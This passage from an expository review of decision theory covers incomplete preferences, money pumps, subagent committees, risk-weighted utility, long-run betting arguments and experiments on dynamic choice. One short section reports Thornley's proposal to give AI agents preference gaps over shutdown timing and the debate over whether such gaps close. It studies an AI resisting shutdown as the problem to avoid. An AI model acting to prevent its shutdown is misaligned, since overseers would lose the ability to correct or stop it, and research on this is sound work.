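- Under the rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the agent may take either bet. If the prize for red rises to $101, it may still take either. It can therefore choose $100 on red over $100 on black, and $100 on black over $101 on red, as in the egg example.
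- If the agent picks one distribution from the set and always uses it, it maximises expected utility.

Each method specifies what the agent may do in every choice, but only the last one always produces the behaviour of an expected utility maximiser. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say the other two differ in the "cost of completeness", which is giving up independence in Gilboa and colleagues' model and transitivity in their own.

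Their model also weakens the idea that behaviour conceals the gaps in an agent's judgements. They prove that an observer who knows all the agent's choices can work out its incomplete judgements, provided that the list of outcomes doesn't have both a best and a worst member. Roughly, the agent judges one option to be at least as good as another if the first does at least as well as the second against every third option. By this test, the agent judges the egg with the dollar to be at least as good as the plain egg, but doesn't rank the album against either egg.

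### Trading the egg away and back

An agent with gaps in its preferences may lose money by trading. Ruth Chang suggested the standard example in 1997. The agent owns the egg, and a trader offers the album for it. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. The agent also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so it may accept again. It then has the egg it started with and a dollar less.

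Thornley and Gustafsson agree that this pump is weaker than those against cyclic preferences, because the agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades. It might keep the album, in which case the trader would only have swapped an album for an egg.

Thornley proposes a rule that removes even the chance of a loss. The agent never chooses an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg for the album, it refuses A− because it ranks A− below the egg. The rule still lets it keep the egg at the start.

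Thornley also proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule matters only if one of them, say B, is worse than A, and then the agent has to take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would also be worse than A, so turning down A could only have led to something worse. The agent would have foreseen this and kept A.

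The rule violates separability. If the agent faces a choice between the album and A− with no earlier choice, it may take either, but if it has just given up the egg, it must take the album. The same two options remain in both cases, so the agent's behaviour depends on an option it can no longer reach.

This is the mildest version of resoluteness. It did not help the risk-weighted agent in Tree 1, but it works here because an agent with a gap in its preferences has no preference to overrule.

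### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson argues that even then the past should not settle the choice. Once the agent holds the album, the egg is a sunk cost, and only the agent's preference between the album and A− should guide it. So accepting A− for the album can't be irrational. But the two trades together are irrational, because the agent could have kept the egg for free. The mistake must therefore be the first trade, in which the agent gives up the egg. He adds that whether this trade was a mistake can't depend on what the agent does later, so the agent should keep the egg even if it would have refused A−.

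More generally, Gustafsson argues for caution when a later choice involves a gap. The agent should not turn down an option for a choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with something it prefers. This caution protects the agent from Chang's pump, but it makes a longer pump possible. Suppose the agent again owns the egg, and knows that a trader will make these offers, each one only if the agent refuses the one before:

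1. Keep the egg, pay $1 and leave.
2. Keep the egg, pay $2 and leave.
3. Swap the egg for the album and leave.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1, or keep the egg for nothing.

At the last offer, the agent might accept or refuse. If it refused the third offer, it could therefore end up with the album minus $1, and it could not get anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and it might choose either. If it refused the first offer, it could therefore end up with the egg minus $2, and it could not get anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So it accepts the first offer and pays $1, although it could have kept the egg for nothing by refusing every offer.

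Thornley's agent avoids this loss because if it refuses to pay $1, it will not later pay $2, and if it refuses the album, it will not later pay a dollar to get it. It foresees that if it refuses the first offer, it will end up with either the album or the egg without paying. Neither is worse than the egg minus $1, and the free egg is better, so by Gustafsson's own standard of caution the agent should refuse to pay.

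The disagreement is therefore about separability. Gustafsson's point about sunk costs is persuasive when looking back would make an agent give up something it now prefers. It is less persuasive here, because the agent's preferences don't determine its choice and it needs some other way to decide. Checking what it has already turned down doesn't require it to give up anything it prefers, and saves it money.

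His argument also assumes that if a preference gap between two options remains when one is made worse, it also remains under some worsening of the other. Francis and Gustafsson accept that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so they do not apply to an agent with preference gaps if the argument for completeness fails.

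On Gustafsson's view, a rational agent can satisfy completeness without having considered every pair of options in advance. The agent needs only a method for ranking any two options when required, just as a calculator can add two numbers without having their sum stored.

### Giving up a ranking or giving up independence

In a 1988 article, *Decision Theory without "Independence" or without "Ordering"*, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compared two ways of departing from expected utility. Some theories, such as Buchak's, keep a complete ranking but drop independence, while Isaac Levi's drops the complete ranking instead. Seidenfeld argued that dropping the ranking is safer when choices come in stages.

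He objects to dropping independence because replacing the options at a later choice point with others the agent finds equally good can then change which plan it prefers at the start. The risk-weighted agent has this problem, since it would pay to avoid a coin toss between two options it finds equally good.

An agent that compares lotteries by a set of utility functions does not have this problem. If it prefers x to y, every function in the set ranks x above y, and also ranks any mixture containing x above the same mixture with y in place of x. Putting a chance event before the choice therefore never reverses the agent's preference, so Gustafsson's money pump for independence doesn't work against it.

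Hammond commented that his premises support both the ranking and independence. Chang's pump shows why an agent with incomplete preferences can't satisfy all of those premises. In a single choice among A, A− and B, the agent never takes A−. If it can instead give up A for a choice between A− and B, separability allows it to end up with A−, but tree invariance rules this out.

McClennen, who defended resolute choice, also commented on the article. On his approach, both arguments depend on the agent treating each later choice as if it were new. A resolute agent doesn't do this, so it can give up either axiom without abandoning its plans. Seidenfeld's comparison is therefore most useful for agents that satisfy separability.

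### Committees with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) instead describes an agent that keeps the option it already has when there is a gap in its preferences between that option and another. If the gap is between mushroom and pepperoni pizza, the agent won't swap either one for the other. An indifferent agent would swap in either direction if it cost nothing.

Wentworth compares such an agent to a committee in which every member has a veto. Each member maximises a utility function, and the committee accepts a trade only if it makes no member worse off. He argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles, and that a finite committee is enough if there are finitely many options. One of his examples is a financial market. Its traders will not spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market's behaviour depends on how it reached its present state.

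A committee of this kind avoids Chang's pump because it never gives up the egg, but it can miss a gain. If someone offers the album for the egg, and would then offer the egg plus a dollar for the album, the committee refuses the first trade and so never gets the dollar. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker accepts that to have a utility function, a system must not only be impossible to pump but also not pass up free money.

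Wentworth later changed his mind. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of such a committee would do better by agreeing to complete its preferences. They imagine that the two of them, John and David, have to share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, they can move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

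Whether both gain depends on how often each trade comes up. Suppose they start with mushroom 20% of the time and anchovy 80% of the time, and get one chance to move to the next topping. With the vetoes, John's expected utility is 1.2 and David's is 2.6. If they drop both vetoes, they have anchovy 20% of the time and pepperoni 80% of the time, and David's expected utility falls to 2.2. So they randomise, with John always giving up his veto and David giving up his with probability 1/4. They then have anchovy 80% of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20%. John's expected utility rises to 1.4 and David's to 2.8.

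Wentworth and Lorell claim that a gain like this is available whenever a system prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option, as with A, A+ and B. If this pattern never occurs, the missing preferences behave like indifference and a utility function describes the system. They conclude that a system with significant gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them.

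They call their argument informal and mention several weaknesses. John and David look ahead when they make their contract but not when they trade. They also need to agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities that suit them both.

Thornley replies that an agent that knows a pepperoni offer is coming can accept anchovy in order to get it, without completing its preferences. He suggests that the agent should reject any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one, and pick freely among the rest. An agent that doesn't look ahead will miss the pepperoni. It won't know this, so the loss gives it no reason to change, though its designer might have a reason to change it.

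Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that they can use probabilities instead and treat each move as a lottery over its possible outcomes. But he conceded that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to keep those gaps, since turning a gap into a preference need not lead the agent to choose anything it now disprefers.

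### Do the gaps close over time?

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, formalised a rule like Thornley's. The agent picks any plan that is acceptable to it now, unless it previously ranked that plan below another currently acceptable one. Petersen wants an agent whose preferences never force it into a sure loss, and which never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain merely because its preferences allow it.

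He proves that the rule achieves both when the agent knows the decision tree. A naive agent that uses it keeps to acceptable plans as long as the probabilities of events don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent doesn't need this restriction, and a resolute agent avoids the failures by construction. The preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as no cycle includes a strict preference.

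Interest in these results comes partly from AI safety. Thornley has proposed designing artificial agents with preferential gaps between outcomes in which they are shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to hasten or prevent shutdown. The proposal would fail if the agents' choices gradually became those of an agent with complete preferences.

Petersen argues, in a part written with Eric Chen, that gaps in an agent's preferences don't close in practice when the agent knows the structure of its decision problem. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but the water was just as acceptable when it set out. If the agent faces choices it had not thought of, some gaps may close. He proves limits on how far they can close, and in the cases he examines they don't close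 at all unless new options appear.

Wentworth objected that the agent's behaviour is what matters for shutdown. As he understands the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the gaps in its preferences close immediately instead of gradually. Petersen replied that an agent that picks B from a menu of A, A+ and B might pick A+ when offered the same menu again, so an observer who inferred a preference for B would make false predictions.

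Each of them is right about a different class of problems. Suppose a coin toss decides which choice an agent faces. After heads it chooses between the egg and the album, and after tails between the album and the egg plus a dollar. If it plans to take the egg after heads and the album after tails, the pattern that no utility function fits, it has an even chance of the egg or the album. If it instead plans to take the album after heads and the egg plus a dollar after tails, it has an even chance of the album or the egg plus a dollar, which is better under every admissible utility function. Petersen's agent would therefore reject the first plan.

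If the agent can also randomise among its plans, Evren's result applies to the whole tree. Under his conditions, any plan the agent finds acceptable maximises the expected value of some admissible utility function. An agent that planned its entire life in one tree would then behave like an expected utility maximiser from the start. But if it plans afresh in each of two separate trees, it may follow a different function each time, so it doesn't behave like any single maximiser over all trees.

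An agent could resist this by refusing to prefer the better plan. That plan gives it the album instead of the egg if the coin lands heads, and the egg with a dollar instead of the album if the coin lands tails. The agent doesn't prefer either result to the one it replaces. Some philosophers think that an agent may lack a preference between two gambles if it knows that, however things turn out, it will have no preference between their results.

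Francis and Gustafsson argue against this with a choice of careers. Suppose someone has a gap between being a lawyer, which pays better, and being a poet, which is more fulfilling. One gamble makes them a lawyer if a coin lands heads and a poet if it lands tails. The other reverses the careers and adds a dollar to each salary. Both gambles offer the same chances of fulfilment, but the second pays more on average, so it is better in one respect the person cares about and no worse in any other. The same reasoning favours taking the album after heads and the egg with a dollar after tails. An agent that does the opposite still shows its gaps in its behaviour, even in a tree it knows completely, but it gives up a 50% chance of an extra dollar.

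## Results about long runs of choices: when the difference shrinks

An agent with an unusual ranking of lotteries may still act much like an expected utility maximiser if it evaluates many gambles together, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over a long series.

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets (Thoma 2019, *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*). Together, a hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have less than a 0.5% chance of losing money.

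Samuelson proved that these two answers conflict with expected utility if the colleague would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, he would rather skip the last one. An expected utility maximiser with this attitude must prefer 99 tosses to 100, and for the same reason 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

A maximiser could refuse the single bet if extra money quickly lost its value, but *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours* uses an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin to show that this would have strange consequences. Suppose Neville refuses an even chance of winning $55 or losing $50 whenever he has less than $20,000. Each extra $105 of wealth must then reduce the value of a further dollar by at least one eleventh. At nearly $20,000, a further dollar is worth less than 1.2% of what it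 was worth to him at $15,000. So with $15,000 he would also refuse an even chance of winning $150,000 or losing $1,500. Maximisers with believable utility functions therefore accept most small bets that favour them.

### The repeated coin toss

The risk-weighted agent can give both of the colleague's answers. Suppose r(p) = p² and utility equals money. The chance that two independent draws from a lottery both reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does, so the lottery's score is the average of the lower of the two draws. For a single toss, the lower draw is −$100 unless both draws win, so the score is ¼ × $200 − ¾ × $100 = −$25.

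| Tosses taken together | Average gain | Risk-weighted score | Score per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 100 | $5,000 | about $4,155 | about $41.55 |
| 10,000 | $500,000 | about $491,500 | about $49.15 |

The agent refuses one or two tosses but accepts three. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the typical distance between two draws grows only with the square root of that number. (Thoma gives $4,004.56 for a hundred tosses, which is lower than the formula yields.) Buchak proved that the score per gamble approaches the gamble's expected utility as the gamble is repeated more times.

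Allais's first problem gives a similar result. Suppose the agent chooses between A and B for each of three charities and adds up their utilities. Choosing B for all three scores about 3.02, while choosing A for all three scores 3. The agent therefore chooses B each time, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong (2009) generalises this to other rules in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. He drops independence and fixes a utility function in advance, because a lottery's spread depends on the utilities of its outcomes. A 99.999% chance of £1 is close to a sure thing for most people, but not for someone who gives winning nothing a utility of minus ten billion.

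He replaces independence with two weaker assumptions:

- If a lottery's standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is a small enough fraction of its average utility, the agent values the lottery at almost its average.
- The agent never prefers a lottery to getting its average utility for certain.

Suppose the agent will face n independent lotteries whose utilities add up. Each has an average utility of at least β, which is positive, and a standard deviation below K. If the agent accepts them all, the total has an average of at least nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. For large n, the spread is tiny compared with the average, so the agent values the whole package at almost its full average. If it refused lotteries that made up a substantial share of that average, the rest would be worth less to it than the whole package. It must therefore accept lotteries that make up nearly all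 of the average.

The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² satisfies both assumptions. The argument therefore guarantees that the agent accepts at least 90% of the tosses in Samuelson's bet when there are more than 450. An agent that considers only the worst outcome violates the first assumption.

Even where the theorem applies, it allows exceptions. An agent that departs from expected utility maximisation in 1% of a million choices does so 10,000 times. The theorem also doesn't imply that one utility function fits all of the agent's choices, so it doesn't establish behavioural equivalence.

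### A lifetime of small risks

Few people face a hundred bets at once, but many face similar bets over the years. Thoma considers someone who can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may make her late or leave her time for a coffee. If the stakes match Samuelson's bet, a resolute risk-weighted agent that plans two days at a time cycles on both days, but one that plans three days at a time takes the train every day. An expected utility maximiser would make the same choice either way, as long as the days don't affect each other.

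The agent's behaviour depends on how far ahead it plans. Thoma appeals to a common view that a rational agent should try to choose as it would if it could consider everything relevant. For a resolute agent that follows Buchak's rule, the relevant considerations include all the other risks in its life. Thoma concludes that such an agent should treat small gambles almost as an expected utility maximiser does, and that Buchak's theory therefore can't justify the everyday caution it was meant to allow. Thoma acknowledges that the step from identical bets to the mixed risks of a real life is partly speculative. But Buchak's result about repetition also applies if the repeated gamble is a typical month of choices.

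A defender of the theory could let agents plan over whatever period they like. Thoma objects that the same function r would then be compatible with accepting every bet, refusing every bet or accepting some of them, so it would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk. This may be a good objection to the theory as an explanation or a guide, but it doesn't show that the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser. An agent that judges each bet alone keeps refusing bets that almost any plausible expected utility maximiser would accept.

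The agent's choices also depend on how it treats its plans. Suppose it faces one toss a day for a hundred days and learns each result before the next choice. A sophisticated agent knows that it will refuse the last toss, so it treats the one before as the last and refuses that too. By the same reasoning, it refuses all hundred. It would pay up to $4,155 for someone to bind it to accept them.

A resolute agent accepts most of the tosses, but not necessarily all. With three tosses, the agent scores $10.94 if it stops as soon as it is ahead and $9.38 if it takes all three. An agent that maximised expected money would never stop early. With a hundred tosses, the resolute agent's best plan must score at least $4,155, and a plan never scores more than its average gain. Each toss adds $50 to that average, so the agent takes at least 83 tosses on average.

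Thoma says that a sophisticated agent chooses the same way whether it learns the results as it goes or only at the end, because it treats each choice as if it were the first. This seems wrong if the earlier bets are still unsettled. Their results are then still to come, so even an agent that satisfies separability should count them. With one or more bets pending, another toss raises the agent's score, and looking ahead from the first day, it accepts all hundred bets.

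Thoma also argues that a sophisticated agent will accept each toss if there is never a known last one and more are likely to follow. Accepting every time is consistent, but so is refusing every time, because an agent that expects to refuse all future tosses values today's toss at −$25.

### Risks already in the background

In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) reach a similar conclusion by considering a single choice. Someone who receives a million dollars might still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, so even lottery A is a gamble over how their life will turn out.

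An expected utility maximiser can ignore this by giving the million a utility equal to the average over those possibilities. The risk-weighted agent can't safely do the same. With r(p) = p², an equal chance of 0, 1 or 2 scores 5/9. If we replace the two lower outcomes with their own risk-weighted score of 1/4, the lottery scores only 4/9. Buchak therefore says the theory applies only to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about.

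Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize in Allais's problems with a bell curve centred on its old utility of 0, 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A now scores about 0.887 and B about 0.900. The agent still prefers D to C, so it chooses B and D, as an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would. Making the agent more cautious by raising p to a higher power doesn't bring back Allais's choices, because the agent switches from D to C before it switches from B to A.

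With a standard deviation of 0.1, powers from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do give A and D. Thoma and Weisberg think a standard deviation that small assumes far too little uncertainty about life. They also consider r(p) = p² already extreme, since such an agent refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers that the bell curves misrepresent how money affects people's lives. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so its curve should have a high peak and a long tail of bad outcomes, while the curve for winning nothing should have a long tail of good ones. If $5 million is also worth only 1.3 times as much as $1 million, r(p) = p² again produces Allais's choices for standard deviations up to 0.17. Buchak admits that all these figures are speculative.

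Her other reply is that people asked about Allais's problems treat the million as a certain outcome, just as people asked about a runaway trolley don't propose jumping in front of it. If the million is itself a gamble, the reasoning behind A and D doesn't apply, but she thinks that reasoning is still good where it does apply. This reply may be enough to defend the rule, but it also means that the rule's best-known difference from expected utility may not appear when people take the rest of their lives into account.

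The size of the prizes also matters. If Thoma and Weisberg's utilities were 0, 3 and 6, with the standard deviation still at 0.2, A would score about 2.887 and B about 2.880, so the agent would take A again. It would still prefer D to C.

Some background risks make a favourable bet better on almost any view. Suppose the agent's other income is uncertain, and the chance that it falls short of the median by at least a given amount drops to 37% of its previous value with each $1,000 added to that amount. Suppose also that the same pattern holds above the median. Winning $200 on a single toss of Samuelson's coin then multiplies the chance of ending below some very low level by about 0.82, while losing $100 multiplies it by about 1.11. The average is about 0.96, so accepting the toss makes a very bad result less likely. It also makes a very good result about 6% more likely, and a similar calculation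 favours accepting at every level in between.

Accepting the toss therefore stochastically dominates refusing it. Any agent that respects stochastic dominance and takes its other income into account will accept the toss, including the risk-weighted agent that values the toss alone at −$25. Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz proved in 2020 that for any two lotteries with different averages, adding some independent background risk to both makes the one with the higher average stochastically dominate the other. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued on similar grounds that stochastic dominance can support much of what expected value reasoning recommends.

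But the agent may not face a suitable risk. If its other income follows a bell curve, accepting Samuelson's bet never dominates refusing it, however wide the curve, because the possible loss always makes the very worst results more likely. The risk-weighted agent may still accept the bet, but other cautious agents may refuse it.

### Correlated bets and large stakes

The square-root calculation assumes that the bets are independent. If a single coin flip settles a hundred of Samuelson's bets, the agent either wins $20,000 or loses $10,000, and scores the package at −$2,500. Even if the correlation between any two bets is only 0.1, the score per bet stays below about $23 however many bets there are, assuming the total roughly follows a bell curve. The agent would then prefer a sure $30 per bet to bets that gain $50 each on average.

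The agent may also refuse a large bet after accepting many small ones. Suppose it has accepted a hundred independent tosses at the original stakes, and someone offers one more toss that wins $20,000 or loses $10,000. Accepting would lower the score of the whole package from about $4,155 to about $2,077, so the agent refuses. An agent that maximised expected money would accept and gain $5,000 on average. Choosing a career or buying a house may resemble this bet more than the small ones.

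### Wealth that compounds

Armstrong's argument also requires gains to add up, whereas reinvested money multiplies. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a startup that has a 20% chance of paying back ten times the investment and otherwise pays nothing. An investor who puts everything into such a startup ten times doubles their money on average each time, but has only about a one in ten million chance of avoiding bankruptcy. If the investor instead receives a fresh £100,000 each year and doesn't reinvest the profits, they have about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten years, and a single success matches the £1 million they would have had by never investing.

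Compounding can also widen the gap between the two rules. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000, and each round is equally likely to raise its wealth by 50% or lower it by 40%. After one round, average wealth is $1,050, but the risk-weighted score with r(p) = p² is $825. After ten rounds, the average is about $1,629, while the score has fallen to about $532.

*On The Independence Axiom* objects that Armstrong's result covers sums and not products. The objection is right about money, but Armstrong adds utilities. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, each round adds or subtracts a fixed amount of utility, and the argument works for any series of bets that raises the expected logarithm enough. A long run therefore doesn't determine which utility function an agent should have.

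The post's author uses an example from ergodicity economics, which Ole Peters and his collaborators developed. In it, an agent maximises long-run growth and measures that growth in a way that suits the process it faces. It uses the logarithm of its wealth if bets multiply its wealth, and wealth itself if they add or subtract fixed sums. The author claims that this violates independence because the agent has no single utility function.

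One commenter replied in 2026 that the agent has one fixed goal, to maximise the expected logarithm of its final wealth, and just needs different policies in different environments. The author answered that a growth maximiser and an agent with logarithmic utility behave the same way when bets compound but differently when gains add up, because the growth maximiser is then risk-neutral while the other agent is still risk-averse.

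Suppose an agent with logarithmic utility and a growth maximiser each have $1,000 and are offered an even chance of gaining $500 or losing $400. If this is the only bet, the agent with logarithmic utility refuses. The growth maximiser also refuses if it regards the bet as the first in a series whose stakes stay proportional to its wealth, but it accepts if it expects the stakes to stay at $500 and $400.

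The commenter argued that this difference disappears when the bets are small compared with the agent's wealth, because the logarithm is then almost a straight line. When the bets are large, risk neutrality is a poor way to pursue growth. With these stakes, for example, two losses leave the agent with $200, which can't cover a third loss. Another commenter thought that the growth rule violates completeness instead, since no single measure suits both a compounding bet and one for fixed sums. The author replied that each bet should have its own measure.

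The author also insisted that the growth maximiser cares about the process that produces its wealth as well as the final amount. Different future bets usually lead to different lotteries over final wealth, so choosing differently in the two environments need not violate independence. The rule departs from expected utility over final wealth if it chooses differently between the same final lotteries because a different process produced them. The author says this can happen and describes a reversal when a shared branch changes from compounding to fixed sums, but gives no numerical example.

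## Experiments on choices made in stages

Experiments can test whether people choose differently between the same final lotteries when the order of chance and choice changes. They can show whether people depart from expected utility and, if so, which premise of the argument about decision trees they give up, but not whether giving it up is rational. Mongin (2019) argues that Allais meant his problems as an argument about how a rational person would choose, not as an empirical claim.

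### Three versions of one gamble

Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, use an example of the common ratio effect in which someone prefers £30 for certain to an 80% chance of £50, but prefers a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. An experimenter can offer the pair with smaller chances in three ways:

- *One draw.* The subject chooses between a 20% chance of £50 and a 25% chance of £30.
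- *A plan.* The subject has a 25% chance of getting through a draw. Before the draw, they must commit themselves to taking either £30 or an 80% chance of £50 if they get through.
- *A later choice.* The draw comes first, and only subjects who get through it make the choice.

The same lotteries are available each time, so tree invariance requires the same choice. If people choose differently in the one-draw version and the plan, they violate Reduction. If they choose differently in the plan and the later choice, they would commit to a choice they would not make when the time came. If their later choice differs from the one they make when simply offered £30 or the gamble, they violate separability. Anyone who shows the common ratio effect must change their answer at one of these steps.

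In *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) gave different groups decision trees of this kind, with real money at stake. The results violated one principle, "timing independence", which requires people to make the same choice whether they commit to it before the chance event or choose after it.

Naive and sophisticated agents would also fail this test. The resolute and recursive agents would pass, but the recursive agent would give different answers in the one-draw version and the plan.

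### Does an earlier risk matter?

In *Are bygones bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2005) report a later experiment that tested separability directly. The subjects were 377 volunteers at the University of Nottingham, and the choice was between £8 for certain and an 80% chance of £14. One group made only this choice. In the second group, each subject first picked one of eight squares on a screen, six of which ended the task with no prize. In the third, each subject first picked six squares, and only one of the eight was a losing square. Subjects in the second and third groups had a one in four chance of reaching the choice.

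Machina's argument predicts that people who show the common ratio effect will gamble more often after surviving an earlier risk. Research on mood suggests the opposite, because people who have just been lucky may not want to take another risk, especially after six narrow escapes. The results supported neither prediction. About half of the subjects who made the choice took the gamble, and the groups did not differ significantly. The group with no earlier risk gambled slightly more often than the others, the reverse of what Machina's argument predicts.

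Only 96 of the 329 subjects who faced an earlier risk got through it, so each group produced about 50 choices. With groups of that size, a difference must be at least about 20 percentage points to be significant on a standard test, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Each subject made only one choice for money. Most experiments ask many questions and pay for one of them, drawn at random. This is cheaper, but it turns the whole session into one large decision tree. Assuming that subjects answer each question as they would if it were the only one already amounts to assuming something close to separability. A thoroughly resolute subject would instead choose a plan for the whole session. The two studies that found the most resolute subjects both pay for one problem at random, so their tests for resoluteness within each problem rely on the assumption that subjects treat the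 problems separately.

### Naive, resolute or sophisticated?

Hey and Lotito wanted to identify each subject's type. In some of their decision trees, the subject can opt out before the draw and instead take a lottery that pays £31 with a 25% chance and £1 otherwise. Whatever happens, this pays £1 more than entering the draw and then choosing the £30.

Someone who shows the common ratio effect and prefers a 20% chance of £50 to the way out could act in three ways. A naive person enters the draw planning to gamble, but chooses the £30 if they get through. Whatever happens, they end up with £1 less than they could have had. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes the way out. A resolute person enters the draw and, if they get through, gambles as planned.

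In practice, a few choices aren't enough to classify anyone, because people are inconsistent. Hey and Lotito report that subjects who answer the same question twice give different answers roughly 25–35% of the time. They therefore gave 50 students at the University of York twelve trees and recorded both what the students chose and how much they bid to play each tree. They then fitted a rank-dependent utility function to each student's 24 responses, once for each type, and picked the type that fitted best. (They counted the recursive method as a form of sophistication.)

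Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a different task with 71 subjects in Rome, most of them students. Each subject divided €40 between "left" and "right", and chance selected one side. The subject then divided the money on that side between two further options, and chance selected one of those. The subjects did this for 27 sets of probabilities. Hey and Panaccione also allowed for myopic subjects, who treat each decision as if it were the last.

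In one of their calculations, left has a 60% chance at each stage, and the subject is moderately cautious and gives extra weight to small probabilities. A resolute subject puts €25.55 on the left and, if left comes up, divides this into €18.33 and €7.22. A naive subject also puts €25.55 on the left, but then divides it equally. A sophisticated subject divides the money equally at both stages.

The table gives the number of subjects of each type. The rows for non-expected-utility subjects include only those whose estimated probability weighting differed significantly from expected utility.

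| Study and group | Subjects | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, all | 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | not included |
| Hey and Lotito, non-expected-utility | 28 | 15 | 12 | 1 | not included |
| Hey and Panaccione, all | 71 | 9 | 39 | 16 | 7 |
| Hey and Panaccione, non-expected-utility | 35 | 2 | 24 | 7 | 2 |

Both studies found many resolute subjects, which surprised the experimenters. Hey and Lotito suggest that their students, who spent 15 minutes on each set of four trees, had time to form a plan and see the point of keeping to it. Naive subjects made up half of one sample but about an eighth of the other.

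The individual classifications are often uncertain. Hey and Lotito give one student as an example of a naive chooser, but under their formula the student has only about a 34% probability of being naive, and 33% for each of the other types. For 35 of the 71 subjects in Hey and Panaccione's study, no type fitted significantly better than all the others.

Part of the difficulty is that all the types behave alike if they maximise expected utility. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues treat expected utility maximisers as a separate type in a similar task with unknown probabilities. Even this separation can't show how people reach their decisions because, as Hey and Panaccione point out, someone who divides the money in proportion to the probabilities makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility.

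A person's type may also vary from problem to problem. *When Allais meets Ulysses* gave the same subjects several versions of the common ratio problems and found that the size of the probabilities strongly affected violations of Reduction and of dynamic consistency. The shares in the table may therefore depend as much on the tasks as on the people.

### When the probabilities are unknown

*Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2021) reports another test, based on Ellsberg's urn, with 157 subjects in Rotterdam. A bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and the other 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The even-numbered cards had the same mix. Each subject chose a colour to bet on if the winning card was odd and a colour to bet on if it was even, with a prize of €10.

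A subject could avoid the unknown odds by betting on blue if the card was odd and yellow if it was even. This bet won on exactly 67 of the 200 cards, however many were blue, and betting on red in both cases won on 66. The subjects then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again. If the card was odd, blue now had unknown odds, while red had a known 33% chance. Someone who dislikes unknown odds and satisfies separability would therefore switch to red, but someone who follows through would stay with blue.

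A separate pair of bets had identified 51 subjects who disliked unknown odds. Of these, 47% failed to follow through and 26% violated separability. The gap would probably have been wider if more of them had started with the mixed bet. Many started with red for both, which gave up only one winning card in 200, and they could then keep red without breaking either principle. Of the 22 who started with a mixed bet, 17 switched to red and four kept their original colours.

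Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) had reached a similar result in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, although they asked subjects to imagine receiving the information. In both studies, about 73% of all subjects satisfied separability. Among subjects who disliked unknown odds, 14.5% followed through in the earlier study and 17.6% in the later one, excluding those who started with red for both.

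These results favour separability over following through, but they don't show whether people are naive or sophisticated. Bleichrodt and colleagues did not tell their subjects that a second choice was coming, so nobody had a reason to plan for it. Georgalos (2016) used a portfolio task with unknown probabilities to distinguish these types. About half of his subjects behaved consistently with the standard rule for updating probabilities. Among those who were not neutral towards unknown probabilities, most were sophisticated and a few were naive or resolute. In Hey and Lotito's study, only five of the 50 students were sophisticated.

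About a quarter of the subjects in Rotterdam were neutral towards unknown odds and satisfied both principles, as expected utility maximisers would. The others departed from expected utility in different ways, so the evidence does not support a single alternative rule for everyone.

### Preferences or mistakes?

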